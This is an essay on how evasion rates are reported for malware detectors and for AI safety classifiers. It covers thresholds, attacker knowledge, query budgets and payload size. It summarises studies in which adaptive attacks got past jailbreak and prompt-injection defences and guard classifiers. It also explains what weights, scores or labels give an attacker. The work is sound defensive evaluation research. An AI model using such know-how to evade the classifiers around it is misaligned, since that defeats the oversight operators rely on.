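# Attacker knowledge in robustness figures: from malware classifiers to AI safety classifiers

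## Two kinds of classifier and what an evasion rate measures

A classifier is a program, usually trained on labelled examples, that sorts inputs into categories. Antivirus products use classifiers to separate malicious files from harmless ones, and companies that run AI models use them to screen users' requests and the model's replies. Malware authors alter their files until a detector lets them through, and people who want prohibited help from an AI model rework their requests to get past its classifiers, which is usually called jailbreaking. Researchers in both fields therefore test classifiers against such attempts and publish the share that succeed.

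Malware researchers tend to report evasion tests with one figure for an attacker who has the classifier itself and another for an attacker who can only send files and watch the response. They often set both figures against the amount of content the attacker had to add to the file. Whether researchers can apply these results, or at least this way of reporting them, to the classifiers around AI models depends first on what the two kinds of classifier do and what the published figures measure.

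### What goes in and what comes out

A malware classifier takes in a program file and returns a number. Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial EXEmples*, a survey and experimental comparison of attacks on Windows malware detectors, write the process as a short chain. A file *z* is a string of bytes. A feature-extraction step φ turns the file into a list of numbers, and a prediction function *f* turns that list into a score, the estimated probability that the file is malware. The classifier flags the file when

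$$f(\phi(z)) \ge \theta$$

where θ is the detection threshold. The file never runs during any of this. The classifier works only on what sits on the disk, which is why the field speaks of static analysis.

Designs differ considerably in φ. MalConv, one of the neural networks in the comparison, learns its own features from raw bytes. Another detector, built from decision trees, uses 2,381 measurements that specialists chose, such as the functions a program imports and the properties of its header. Training requires a very large number of labelled files. *EMBER2024* (2025), a public benchmark, supplies features and labels for more than 3.2 million files in six formats.

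An AI safety classifier takes in text and sometimes images, and can be used at more than one point in an exchange. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a paper on building such classifiers, separates prompt moderation, which checks whether the user's request is unsafe, from response moderation, which checks whether the answer is unsafe given the request. Prompt moderation happens before the AI model writes anything, and a flag at that stage need not lead to a refusal. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open classifier for prompts only, also lists routing, logging, escalation and additional review as ways a service can use the result.

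A classifier can check a model's answer after it is finished or while the model is still writing it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes both kinds. One version judges a complete text, and the other checks the answer token by token (a token is a word or part of one). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange classifier" from the AI company Anthropic that assesses the prompt on its own, then keeps reassessing the answer in light of the prompt as the model writes.

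AI safety classifiers differ from malware detectors in two ways that affect how evasions are counted. First, the AI model behind the classifier has its own training to refuse, so it may still refuse a request that gets past the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) accordingly presents classifiers as an additional layer of protection around a model that the company has also trained to respond safely. Second, a written policy defines what counts as malicious, and that policy varies from one provider to the next. The Qwen Team uses a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose policy applies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as a second input, so the same text can be prohibited on one site and allowed on another. In a test of an AI safety classifier, "malicious" therefore always means malicious under a particular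 policy.

### Published guard models and hidden classifiers

Some developers publish the weights of their classifiers, the numbers a model learns in training. These classifiers, usually called guard models, include Qwen3Guard, HaloGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Anyone can download one, run it as often as they like and examine every step of its arithmetic.

Other classifiers stay inside a hosted service. OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open version of an approach it developed for Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that outsiders can't download. Anthropic runs classifiers around Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, and little of them is visible from outside. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks run on every request and cover the files, search results and stored memory that the model reads as well as the user's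 latest message. When one fires in the ordinary apps, the user gets a notice and, by default, an answer from a less capable model, but the page mentions no score.

OpenAI's moderation service falls between the two. Its weights are private, but according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it returns a yes-or-no flag and a separate score for each category of harm. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a developer can also get scores for a prompt and the generated answer along with the answer itself, and then decide how to act on them. A classifier can therefore have private weights but visible scores. Conversely, an attacker who has a guard model's weights can't tell from them whether a particular service uses that model, at what threshold, or with what other defenses.

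### Counting what gets through

In an invented example, a classifier is tested on 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless inputs, which could be files or prompts. It gives each input a score between 0 and 1, and its operator has set the threshold for flagging at 0.8. It flags 900 of the malicious inputs and 10 of the harmless ones. The detection rate, the share of malicious inputs flagged, is 90%. The evasion rate, the share of malicious inputs not flagged, is 10%. The false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs flagged, is 1%.

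Now the operator lowers the threshold to 0.6 and changes nothing else. More inputs of both kinds cross the line.

| Invented test | Malicious flagged (of 1,000) | Harmless flagged (of 1,000) | Detection rate | Evasion rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.8, inputs as found | 900 | 10 | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| Threshold 0.6, inputs as found | 950 | 50 | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Threshold 0.8, malicious inputs reworked | 600 | 10 | 60% | 40% | 1% |

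The evasion rate halves from the first row to the second, even though the model is the same. The threshold in use is called the operating point. Researchers usually identify it by the false positive rate it produces, because a raw score of 0.8 means different things in different models. An evasion rate without an operating point is nearly useless, because a classifier that flags everything has an evasion rate of zero.

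*EXE-Bench* (2026), a ranking of Windows malware detectors, says that malware researchers generally set the detection threshold at a 1% false positive rate. In one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the system refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Some of those conversations may deserve refusal, so this is not quite a false positive rate, but it is a much stricter limit on false alarms. A strict limit is needed because harmless requests can far outnumber malicious ones. If 100 of a million requests are malicious, a classifier with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate correctly flags 90 requests and wrongly flags 9,999.

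Operators do move this line on purpose. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the company lets its cybersecurity classifiers block requests that are probably benign so that they miss fewer harmful ones. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, whereas retraining can in principle reduce both. Retraining also produces a different classifier, so the old figures no longer apply. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a later update in which the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, made new training data and trained the classifier again.

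In the third row, someone has modified the malicious inputs to get them past the classifier, and 400 of the 1,000 now escape, an evasion rate of 40%. Of those 400, 100 already escaped before they were modified. A study that starts with only the 900 inputs the classifier originally caught would count 300 escapes and report a rate of 33%. Both figures are correct, but readers can't compare them without knowing the denominators.

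In a malware study, counting the files that escape detection is more or less enough. Demetrio and colleagues consider only changes that preserve the program's behaviour, so a file that escapes detection is still working malware. A prompt that escapes a safety classifier must still get a harmful answer from the AI model. If the model refuses 250 of the 400 escaped requests, answers 50 too vaguely to be of use and gives harmful answers to the other 100, the evasion rate is 40% but the attack success rate, the share of all 1,000 attempts that reach the attacker's goal, is 10%. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and evaluation of defences against jailbreaks, report the two rates separately and call the evasion rate the "pass guardrail rate". Someone also has to decide which answers count as harmful, and an attack success rate is only as clear as the criterion for that decision.

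### What the attacker has to work with

All of these rates depend on who reworked the inputs. In a white-box test, the attacker has the model's parameters, also called weights, and can compute with them. For many neural networks, this includes calculating the gradient, which shows how small changes to the input's numerical representation would raise or lower the score. The term "white-box" can also imply much more knowledge than the weights alone. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines white-box attackers as having full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and extends the term to attackers who know what other defences are in place.

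In a black-box query test, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the responses. With score feedback, which OpenAI's moderation service gives, the attacker sees the classifier's numerical confidence and can tell which of two failed attempts came closer. With label feedback, such as the notice in Claude's apps, the attacker sees only whether the input was flagged. The query budget is the number of submissions the test allows, and it affects both how hard evasion is and how the evasion rate is calculated. If an attacker has ten tries at each of 1,000 inputs, uses all of them, and succeeds exactly once on 400 of the inputs, then 40% of inputs got through but only 4% of submissions did.

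In a transfer test, the attacker prepares inputs against one model, often with full access to it, and then tries them on another. Demetrio and colleagues class this as a black-box method because the attacker needs no inside knowledge of the final target. This matters for guard models because an attacker could practise on a published one before attacking a hidden one. NIST also recognises a range of "gray-box" cases between full knowledge and none.

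Payload size, a measure used in the malware studies, is the amount of content the attacker adds or changes to escape detection, in bytes or as a share of the file. "Payload" here means material whose only purpose is to affect the classifier's score, whereas in ordinary security usage it means the part of the malware that does the damage. Researchers report payload size because an evasion rate achieved with a tiny change is a different finding about the classifier from the same rate achieved by doubling the file.

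### Three meanings of "carry over"

The claim that malware results carry over to AI safety classifiers is hard to believe if it means that the evasion rates will be similar. An evasion rate describes one classifier at one operating point on one set of inputs, and in the invented example it changed when the threshold did. If 40% of reworked files get past a malware detector, that is little reason to expect about 40% of reworked prompts to get past a guard model. The two rates would agree only by coincidence or because of some common cause that nobody has yet described.

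It is more plausible that the patterns among the numbers carry over from malware classifiers to AI safety classifiers. These patterns include which attacker does better and by how much, and how much it helps to have more queries or to see scores instead of labels. Part of this is true by logic. An attacker who holds the parameters can run a private copy of the classifier and query it without limit, so the best possible white-box attack on that classifier can't do worse than the best possible query attack. A larger query budget can't hurt an attacker who is free to leave queries unused. But studies test particular attacks, never the best possible ones, and a weak white-box method can lose to a good query method. Decision trees, for example, have no gradient to follow, so Demetrio and colleagues use query methods against them. Defenders need to know the size of the gap between attackers, and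 that has to be measured. Evidence from malware could suggest what to look for in AI safety classifiers, but only tests on those classifiers can establish it.

The last possibility is that the reporting conventions carry over, whether or not the numbers and patterns do. A study of guard models could state the attacker's knowledge, the feedback, the query budget and the operating point, just as a malware study can. This would help readers even if every result differed from those for malware. This claim is the easiest of them to accept in general, but it is harder to accept in detail. Reporting a quantity is worthwhile only if it measures something in the new setting. It isn't clear what payload size would measure in a prompt, where the attacker may rewrite the whole text and a longer version doesn't obviously take more effort.

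Anyone who adopts the conventions also has to choose which attacker the headline figure should describe, and researchers and developers disagree about this. The worst-case position is that a robustness figure should come from attackers who know the defence and design their attacks for it, because easier tests make weak classifiers look strong. The likely-attacker position is that tests should imitate the people a service will face, and that the results should include the time, skill and money the attacks took. The full-description position is that "white-box" and "black-box" are too coarse to be useful, and that a study should list what the attacker knew, what they could do and what they got back from the classifier.

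## How malware studies report evasion by attacker knowledge and payload size

Researchers can measure how much an attacker's knowledge matters by repeating attacks on the same files and changing only what the attacker has available. Demetrio and colleagues did roughly this in *Adversarial EXEmples*, using 104 malicious Windows programs and six classifiers: the decision-tree model, MalConv and four variants of a deeper neural network that also reads raw bytes. The developers had trained two of those variants on EMBER, a collection of about 1.1 million files that preceded EMBER2024, and the other two on a proprietary collection of 16.3 million. The team set each classifier's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of harmless files.

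They then ran white-box, transfer and query tests and kept the results separate. The white-box attacks targeted only the five networks. Transfer tests from each network to all the other classifiers had uneven results. The query test allowed 3,000 queries per file, with score feedback.

The query attacks generally did worse than the white-box ones, even with 3,000 tries, although one attack family that failed against MalConv with gradients succeeded with queries. Against most of the networks, the white-box attacks needed a payload of only about 2% of the input.

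The ranking of the attackers is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. With 104 files, chance can move a detection rate near 50% by about ten points in either direction. The EMBER collection also contains 37 of the 104 files, so some of the classifiers may have been trained on part of the test set.

The 2% figure also needs careful reading, because the paper uses two denominators for payload size. In the white-box results, the payload is a share of the network's input window, which is the part at the start of a file that the network reads. That window is 100 KB for the deeper networks and 1 MB for MalConv. In the query results, the payload is a share of the average file size. Three kilobytes of added content is therefore 3% of the smaller window, 0.3% of the larger one, and a different percentage of the file. Content added outside the window increases the file size but doesn't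 reach the network.

### Finer grades of knowledge

Some of the same researchers have since moved from single classifiers to whole detection systems. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built detectors with three stages: a list of known byte patterns (signatures), a classifier that analyzes the file, and another that analyzes its behavior as it runs in an emulator. They defined four attackers. The first knows nothing about the system, the second has the signatures, the third has the file classifier, and the fourth has both. All four start from the same 700 malware samples and can make at most 500 queries per attack. The team tuned all 37 versions of the system to a false positive rate of about 1%.

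In the standard version, the signatures stopped about 75% of attacks, both from the attacker who knew nothing and from the attacker who had stolen the file classifier but didn't know about the signatures. Once the attacker had the signatures, the share fell to about 25%. Full access to the classifier, whether a neural network or a set of decision trees, didn't help an attacker get files past signatures they didn't know about.

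Ponte and colleagues also count evasion differently from the earlier study. They try several attacks on each file and count the file as having evaded detection if any of them works. This gives a lower detection rate than averaging over attacks would, and is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve. Even so, they describe their robustness figures as an upper bound, because they prepared the attacks against parts of the system and then transferred them to the whole.

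Attackers who differ in knowledge can also differ in what they are allowed to change. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested a detector that its operators update as malware changes. White-box attacks evaded the undefended version 100% of the time, and black-box attacks 13% of the time. This 87-point gap can't be attributed to knowledge of the model alone, because the two attackers also worked under different constraints. The white-box attacker could alter the numbers that represent a file without having to produce a file that matched them. The black-box attacker had to alter real programs, keep them working and add no more than 5% to their size.

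The success rate also depends on the target model. When Li and colleagues ran the same black-box attack on MalConv as a check, it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### Detection, payload and queries together

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, measured directly how much evasion an attacker gets for a given amount of added content. They attacked MalConv and the decision-tree model with 500 malware samples, using only queries. Their two attack families, padding and section injection, both add content that the program never runs. The attack tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

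$$\text{malware score} + \lambda \times \text{bytes added}$$

The number λ sets the penalty for each added byte. When λ is very low, the attack optimizes the score with almost no limit on how much content it adds. Raising λ makes the payload smaller, and the classifier catches more of the files. The researchers could therefore trace how detection changes with payload size by running the attack at several values of λ.

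The table gives their results as the share of files still detected and the average payload. The first row comes from 15,000 unmodified malware files, from which they drew the 500 at random.

| Feedback, queries, price per byte | Decision trees, section injection | MalConv, section injection | Decision trees, padding | MalConv, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95% | 69% | 95% | 69% |
| Scores, 500 queries, low price | 14% at 1,227 KB | 4% at 935 KB | 28% at 941 KB | 6% at 927 KB |
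| Scores, 500 queries, middle price | 22% at 643 KB | 10% at 487 KB | 33% at 413 KB | 6% at 511 KB |
| Scores, 500 queries, high price | 57% at 356 KB | 39% at 359 KB | 52% at 302 KB | 63% at 298 KB |
| Labels only, 30 queries | 31% at 1,080 KB | 4% at 880 KB | 35% at 945 KB | 6% at 835 KB |
| Labels only, 500 queries | 21% at 830 KB | 4% at 490 KB | 30% at 661 KB | 5% at 473 KB |

When a section-injection attack saw the classifier's scores and made 500 queries, the decision trees detected 14%, 22% or 57% of the files, depending on the attack's penalty on each added byte. The evasion rate was therefore 86%, 78% or 43%. A researcher could truthfully publish any of these as the evasion rate for this classifier, attack, kind of feedback and query budget, but a defender would probably draw different conclusions from 43% and 86%.

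The three results also show that added content had less effect beyond 643 KB. Adding 287 KB to go from 356 KB to 643 KB lowered detection by 35 points. Adding another 584 KB to reach 1,227 KB lowered it by only eight more.

Leaving out payload size can even reverse a comparison between attackers. An attacker who saw only labels and made 30 queries brought detection down to 31%, while one who saw scores and made 500 queries, but faced a heavy penalty for each added byte, only brought it down to 57%. On detection rates alone, the attacker with less information and fewer queries looks much stronger, but that attacker also added three times as much content.

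With 500 queries instead of 30, the label-only attacker reduced detection from 31% to 21% and the average payload from 1,080 KB to 830 KB. Reporting only the detection rate would leave out the reduction in payload size.

On this evidence, hiding the classifier's scores and showing only labels would have made the attacker add some extra content but protected very few files. At 500 queries, the label-only attacker reduced detection to 21% with an 830 KB payload, and the score attacker with the middle penalty on payload size reduced it to 22% with 643 KB. Linear interpolation between the two nearest score results puts detection at roughly 19% for a score attacker with an 830 KB payload. At equal payload size, the difference is then about two points, or ten files out of 500.

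Under section injection, the label-only attacker cut MalConv's detection rate to 4% with a 490 KB payload, while the score attacker cut it only to 10% with nearly the same payload. The score attacker could have ignored the scores, so its weaker result must come from how the attack used them. The score version could accept a somewhat higher risk of detection in return for a smaller payload, whereas the label version discarded every file that the classifier still caught.

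Demetrio and colleagues give a practical reason to report size, because a file that has grown a lot or gained many new sections may look suspicious for that reason alone. They criticise an earlier study of automated evasion for leaving out the final file size. They also tried adding random bytes, and detection fell only slightly as the amount grew, so size alone doesn't explain their results.

More recently, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) called the raw evasion rate "an insufficient measure of generator quality" and also compared several evasion tools on file growth. The consistently successful tool also made files grow the most, while another reduced scores the most relative to file growth, so the ranking depends on which measure matters to the reader.

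Studies have no agreed definition of a small payload. *Adversarial EXEmples* estimates that its 2% payloads come to about 3 KB. The smallest average in the table above is 298 KB, roughly a hundred times as much, and the paper reporting it also describes its payloads as small. An average in kilobytes also gives little indication of how large a payload is relative to any particular file, since 300 KB is a minor addition to a large installer but several times the size of a small program.

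### Detection as a curve

*Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (Huang, Verma and colleagues, 2019) plots the detection rate against the strength of the attack. The researchers, who worked at the security company McAfee, tested a detector that uses 491 measurements of the requests a program makes to Windows, known as API calls. On 28,874 malware samples, they varied how many of these measurements the attacker raises, from none to 14, and how far the attacker raises each one. As in the previous study, random changes made little difference to the detection rate.

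A curve of detection rate against the number of changed measurements lets readers compare attacks at the same strength. Single figures can mix differences in strength with differences in knowledge. The white-box attack brought detection down to 9.9% with 12 measurements changed. The study's grey-box attacker, who knew the 491 measurements but not the model, brought it down to 14.7% with two changed. Because the attacks differed in strength, the gap of about five points doesn't show how much not knowing the model hindered the attacker.

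Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew that the detector used API calls but didn't know how it converted them into numbers. The detector still caught 69.5% of that attacker's files. Knowing the input format seems to have mattered a great deal here, even though neither attacker had the model.

The Robust Android Malware Detection Competition was held at the 2025 IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) won one of its tracks, and describe the rules and their system in *DeepTrust*. A detector first had to keep its false positive rate at or below 1%. The organisers then measured its detection rate when the attacker could change 0, 25, 50 or 100 features of an app, and the result at 100 decided the winner. The attacker knew the features and could query the detector without limit and see its scores.

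| Detector | False positive rate | No changes | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust (winner) | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| SecSVM (baseline) | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| wAdvNet (a component of DeepTrust) | 0.44% | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| DREBIN (baseline) | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The four detectors are within three points of each other when there is no attack. After 25 changes, one catches almost none of the malware while another still catches more than two fifths, a difference that an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown.

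The ranking of detectors can also change with the number of changes the attacker makes. At the same false positive rate, wAdvNet does slightly better than SecSVM at 25 changes and slightly worse at 50 and 100. The differences are only one or two points on 1,250 malicious apps, too small to justify choosing one product over another. Still, testing only at 25 changes would give a different answer about which detector is more robust than testing only at 100, even if both tests were done correctly.

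Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report their win as an improvement of 266% over the next-best competitor. This is correct, since 19.9% is about 3.7 times 5.4%, but the best detector in the competition still missed about four out of five malicious apps at the strongest setting. The comparison under the 1% rule also isn't quite equal, because DeepTrust used almost all of its allowance for false alarms and SecSVM used less than half. I doubt this explains much of the large gap at 25 changes, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

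### Overhead limits and repeated runs

When a detector runs a program in a sandbox (an isolated machine) and classifies the sequence of API calls the program makes, payload size is the number of calls the attacker adds. Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) attacked such detectors in *Tarallo*, limiting the added calls to a percentage of the original sequence. They first compared their method with an earlier one and with random additions, using only recorded sequences.

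| Limit on added calls | Tarallo | Earlier method | Random additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 65% | 27% |
| 50% | 98% | 86% | 37% |
| 70% | 99% | 93% | 70% |

At the loosest limit, random additions evade the detector 70% of the time, which makes a success rate of 93% much less impressive. The two designed methods have nearly equal success rates at that limit but are 32 points apart at the 20% limit. They also differ in the average number of calls they add, which is 27 for Tarallo and 202 for the earlier method. The medians are 12 and 110, so a minority of difficult programs raises both averages.

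Modified programs are harder to test than modified recordings, because the same malware can behave differently each time it runs. Digregorio and colleagues therefore ran each program five times before the modification and five times after it, and counted success per run. A program that evades detection in three of five runs contributes three successes and two failures. Five runs are more informative than one, which might succeed by luck, but the resulting percentage is a share of runs, not of programs.

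It also makes the success rate of the better of the team's two strategies fall as the limit on added calls loosens, from 87% at a limit of 5% to 75% at 20% and 65% at 120%. The number of successful runs rose from 629 to 837 to 1,018, but the total number of runs rose faster, from 723 to 1,120 to 1,571. A looser limit let the team attempt programs that they couldn't have modified within a tighter one, and these were harder to get past the detector reliably. The team adds that long modifications are more fragile when a program's behaviour varies.

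The paper's headline success rate for modified programs is up to 99%. This comes from 72 of 73 runs, or about 15 programs, under the tightest limit and with the narrowest choice of calls to add.

### Thresholds and baselines

The two studies by Demetrio and colleagues share two classifiers and much of their method, but their results are not safe to compare directly because the classifiers operate at different false alarm rates. *Adversarial EXEmples* allows the classifiers to flag 0.1% of harmless files. In the study of payload size, MalConv flags 3.5% and the decision trees flag 3.9%, which is 35 to 39 times as many.

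| Study | False positive rate | Malware detected before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial EXEmples* | 0.1% | 92% (MalConv), 96% (decision trees), about 50% (two networks) |
| Demetrio and colleagues on payload size | 3.5% (MalConv), 3.9% (decision trees) | 69% (MalConv), 95% (decision trees) |
| Huang and colleagues | 3.6% | 88% |
| Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues | at most 1% | 78% (winner) |
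| Li and colleagues | 0.5%, 1% and 2% | 100%, by selection |

A strict limit on false alarms makes evasion easier, because the attacker doesn't have to lower the score as far to get under the threshold. Li and colleagues report that the same white-box attack on one of their defended detectors succeeded 40% of the time at a false positive rate of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. The set of files changed somewhat between these tests, but evasion fell as the limit was loosened, as expected.

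The baselines suggest that readers can't simply correct for the threshold. MalConv detected 92% of malware at the strict setting in one study and only 69% at the lenient setting in the other, although a more lenient threshold alone would raise detection. The test files were different. One measurement used EMBER's own test set, and the other used malware from the scanning service VirusTotal and harmless programs from GitHub. A false positive rate depends on both the classifier and the harmless files it is tested on, so the same threshold may give 1% on one collection and 4% on another.

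MalConv's low baseline also affects how to interpret its detection rate in the payload table. With padding at the high penalty per byte, MalConv detected 63% of the files. More than a third of the malware escaped, but the attack accounts for only about six points of that, because MalConv detected only 69% of unmodified malware. The same attack lowered the decision trees' detection rate by 43 points, from 95% to 52%.

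Which classifier did better depends on whether the measure is the detection rate under attack or the drop the attack caused. The classifier that still caught 63% is the better choice for that exact situation, but the attack barely affected MalConv and badly damaged the decision trees. MalConv still isn't robust, since the same attack with a lower penalty per byte reduced its detection rate to 6%. In *Adversarial EXEmples*, the results for the two networks trained on the proprietary collection also need careful interpretation, because those networks detected only about half of the malware in EMBER's test set before any attack.

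Evasion counts, like percentages, can include malware that the detector would have missed without any modification. Huang and colleagues report that 26,015 of their 28,874 samples evaded the detector in the white-box test. They also report that it detects 88.3% of unmodified malware. If that rate held for the 28,874 samples, about 3,400 of them would have evaded the detector unmodified, and the count of 26,015 includes them.

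Starting only with malware that the classifier already detects avoids this, but it creates a problem when a study compares several classifiers, because each detects a different set of files. Li and colleagues used only malware that all nine of their detectors caught, so every detector faced the same files and the success rates share a denominator. This made the test smaller and easier. The common set had between 54 and 541 files, depending on the month and the threshold, and consisted of malware that even the weakest detector recognised.

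In a black-box test, Digregorio and colleagues prepared programs against one detector and tried them on another. They first set the second detector to the recommended false positive rate of 0.1%, but at that setting it couldn't reliably identify even the original malware, so they couldn't measure evasion. They then lowered the threshold until the detector caught enough of the original malware, which raised the false positive rate to between 10% and 32.5%. At those settings, between 47% and 63% of the modified runs escaped detection. Few people would keep an antivirus product that flagged one harmless program in ten, so these escape rates come from settings unlikely to be used in practice.

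## The case for testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A malware study that tests several attackers produces several evasion rates, and anyone who relies on the classifier has to decide which one to trust. Supporters of worst-case testing choose the rate for the best-informed attacker. Much of their reasoning comes from research on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) turned that reasoning into a guide for testing defences.

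### The argument from secrecy

Carlini and colleagues want every defence to come with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, no experiment can contradict the claim that the defence works. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883, in assuming that the attacker knows how the whole system works, except perhaps for a small secret such as a key. A secret is acceptable if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and attackers can't work it out by querying the system.

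An encryption key meets both conditions, but the parts of an AI safety classifier mostly don't. An operator can change the threshold in a moment, but an attacker who sees scores and decisions can soon estimate it. The weights are harder to recover through queries, but replacing them means retraining the classifier. The retrained classifier could still share many weaknesses with the one that leaked because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, inputs that fool one model often fool another with a different design and different training data.

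A robustness figure that depends on a secret is valid only while the secret lasts. The signatures in Ponte and colleagues' malware detector, for example, stopped far fewer attacks once the attacker had them. After a leak, an operator who had published only the figure for uninformed attackers would have had to withdraw it, while the figure for informed attackers would still be valid.

### Static and adaptive tests

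A static test uses a list of attacks fixed in advance. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. If the developers change the defence, they need a new adaptive test.

Carlini and colleagues give a common definition of robustness that shows why the difference matters:

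$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is an input and *y* its correct label. The attacker may replace *x* with any *x′* whose distance *D* from *x* is below a limit ε, and *L* measures the classifier *f*'s error on *x′*. The formula finds the largest *L* the attacker can cause for each input and averages these values over all inputs. If *L* is 1 when the classifier misses a malicious input and 0 when it flags one, the result is the evasion rate against a perfect attacker.

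Testers can rarely compute that maximum, so they use the best attack they can find instead. In a static test, they try only attacks that worked on earlier systems. Random testing also tends to miss rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker can search for one deliberately. Carlini and colleagues therefore call non-adaptive evaluation "of very limited utility".

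The history of image classifiers supports them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks later bypassed over 50 published defences. Developers responded to this record. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

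Tramèr and colleagues then took 13 recent defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, usually with simpler attacks than the developers had tried. Many developers had tested their defence with an attack that beat an earlier one, without adapting it. The team chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for defences in general. But it didn't choose them for their results, and independent reviewers had accepted every one.

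### The same problem in language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an outsider hides in material an AI model reads). Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

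Nasr and colleagues regard defending language models as the same adversarial problem that researchers had already studied for a decade in earlier classifiers, and they say language-model defences are now tested in a way that is "strictly worse" than at the start of that decade. Developers tend to reuse a fixed set of known prompts, or to run a general-purpose automated attack with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence. Researchers who tested image classifiers at least had algorithms that reliably found inputs the classifier got wrong and needed little computation. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and skilled people still outperform them.

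Four of the 12 defences were separate classifiers that screen text for a language model. These are the most similar to the AI safety classifiers considered here, although Nasr and colleagues tested them on prompt injections, which need not ask for prohibited content. None withstood the attacks, but Nasr and colleagues still think such classifiers are useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers.

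Another of the 12 defences relied on keeping a prompt hidden from the attacker. Secrecy gave some protection, but attacks still succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know the prompt, compared with 95% when the attacker did.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google DeepMind's reasons for adaptive testing. In 1,799 test prompts, attacks designed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist prompt injections. When the team designed new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the most successful method worked 54% of the time in one scenario and 95% in another.

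These scenarios differ from the 1,799 prompts, so the gap between 18% and 95% doesn't come from adaptation alone. But Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped at the static test. They also automate their adaptive attacks, because reworking them by hand is too slow to keep up with new versions of a model.

Shi and colleagues recommend running static tests as well. Across eight defences and three attack methods, the adaptive version of the attack did worse than the static one in 8 of 24 cases. They suspect that a defence can give an attack's search misleading feedback while remaining vulnerable to attacks prepared elsewhere. A tester who wants the worst case therefore has to try both and report the higher success rate.

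Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compare safety training with the history of computer security. In programming languages such as C, a flaw can let a user's input overwrite parts of a program's memory. Decades of defences have failed to end such attacks, and these flaws still make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year. The lasting remedies are languages that rule out the error and mathematical proofs that a program is free of it. Williams-King and colleagues also liken safety training to the way engineers added security to internet routing later, which left gaps because the original design hadn't provided for it. They predict that attackers will keep winning against language models until developers find more principled defences.

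This history is a good reason to expect attackers to adapt. It is weaker evidence about how well a classifier could eventually do, because a programming language can define a memory error exactly and forbid it, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful request.

### Attackers without full access

An attacker who "knows the defence" might know its general design, its threshold or every parameter, so a test has to specify which. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, do this for a jailbreak detector called JBShield:

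| Part of the threat model | What Derya and Sunar specify |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the AI model | Weights, internal activations and gradients |
| Knowledge of the detector | Its calibration data, its thresholds and the internal signals it measures |
| What the attacker can't change | The model's weights and the defender's calibration data |
| Effort | At most 600 rounds of optimization per prompt |
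| Success | A named judge finds the answer unsafe, and the detector doesn't flag the prompt |

This attacker has almost complete knowledge but a limited budget. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all and don't count a few days of computing as real protection. Either attacker could be called "worst-case", so readers can tell them apart only from the written threat model.

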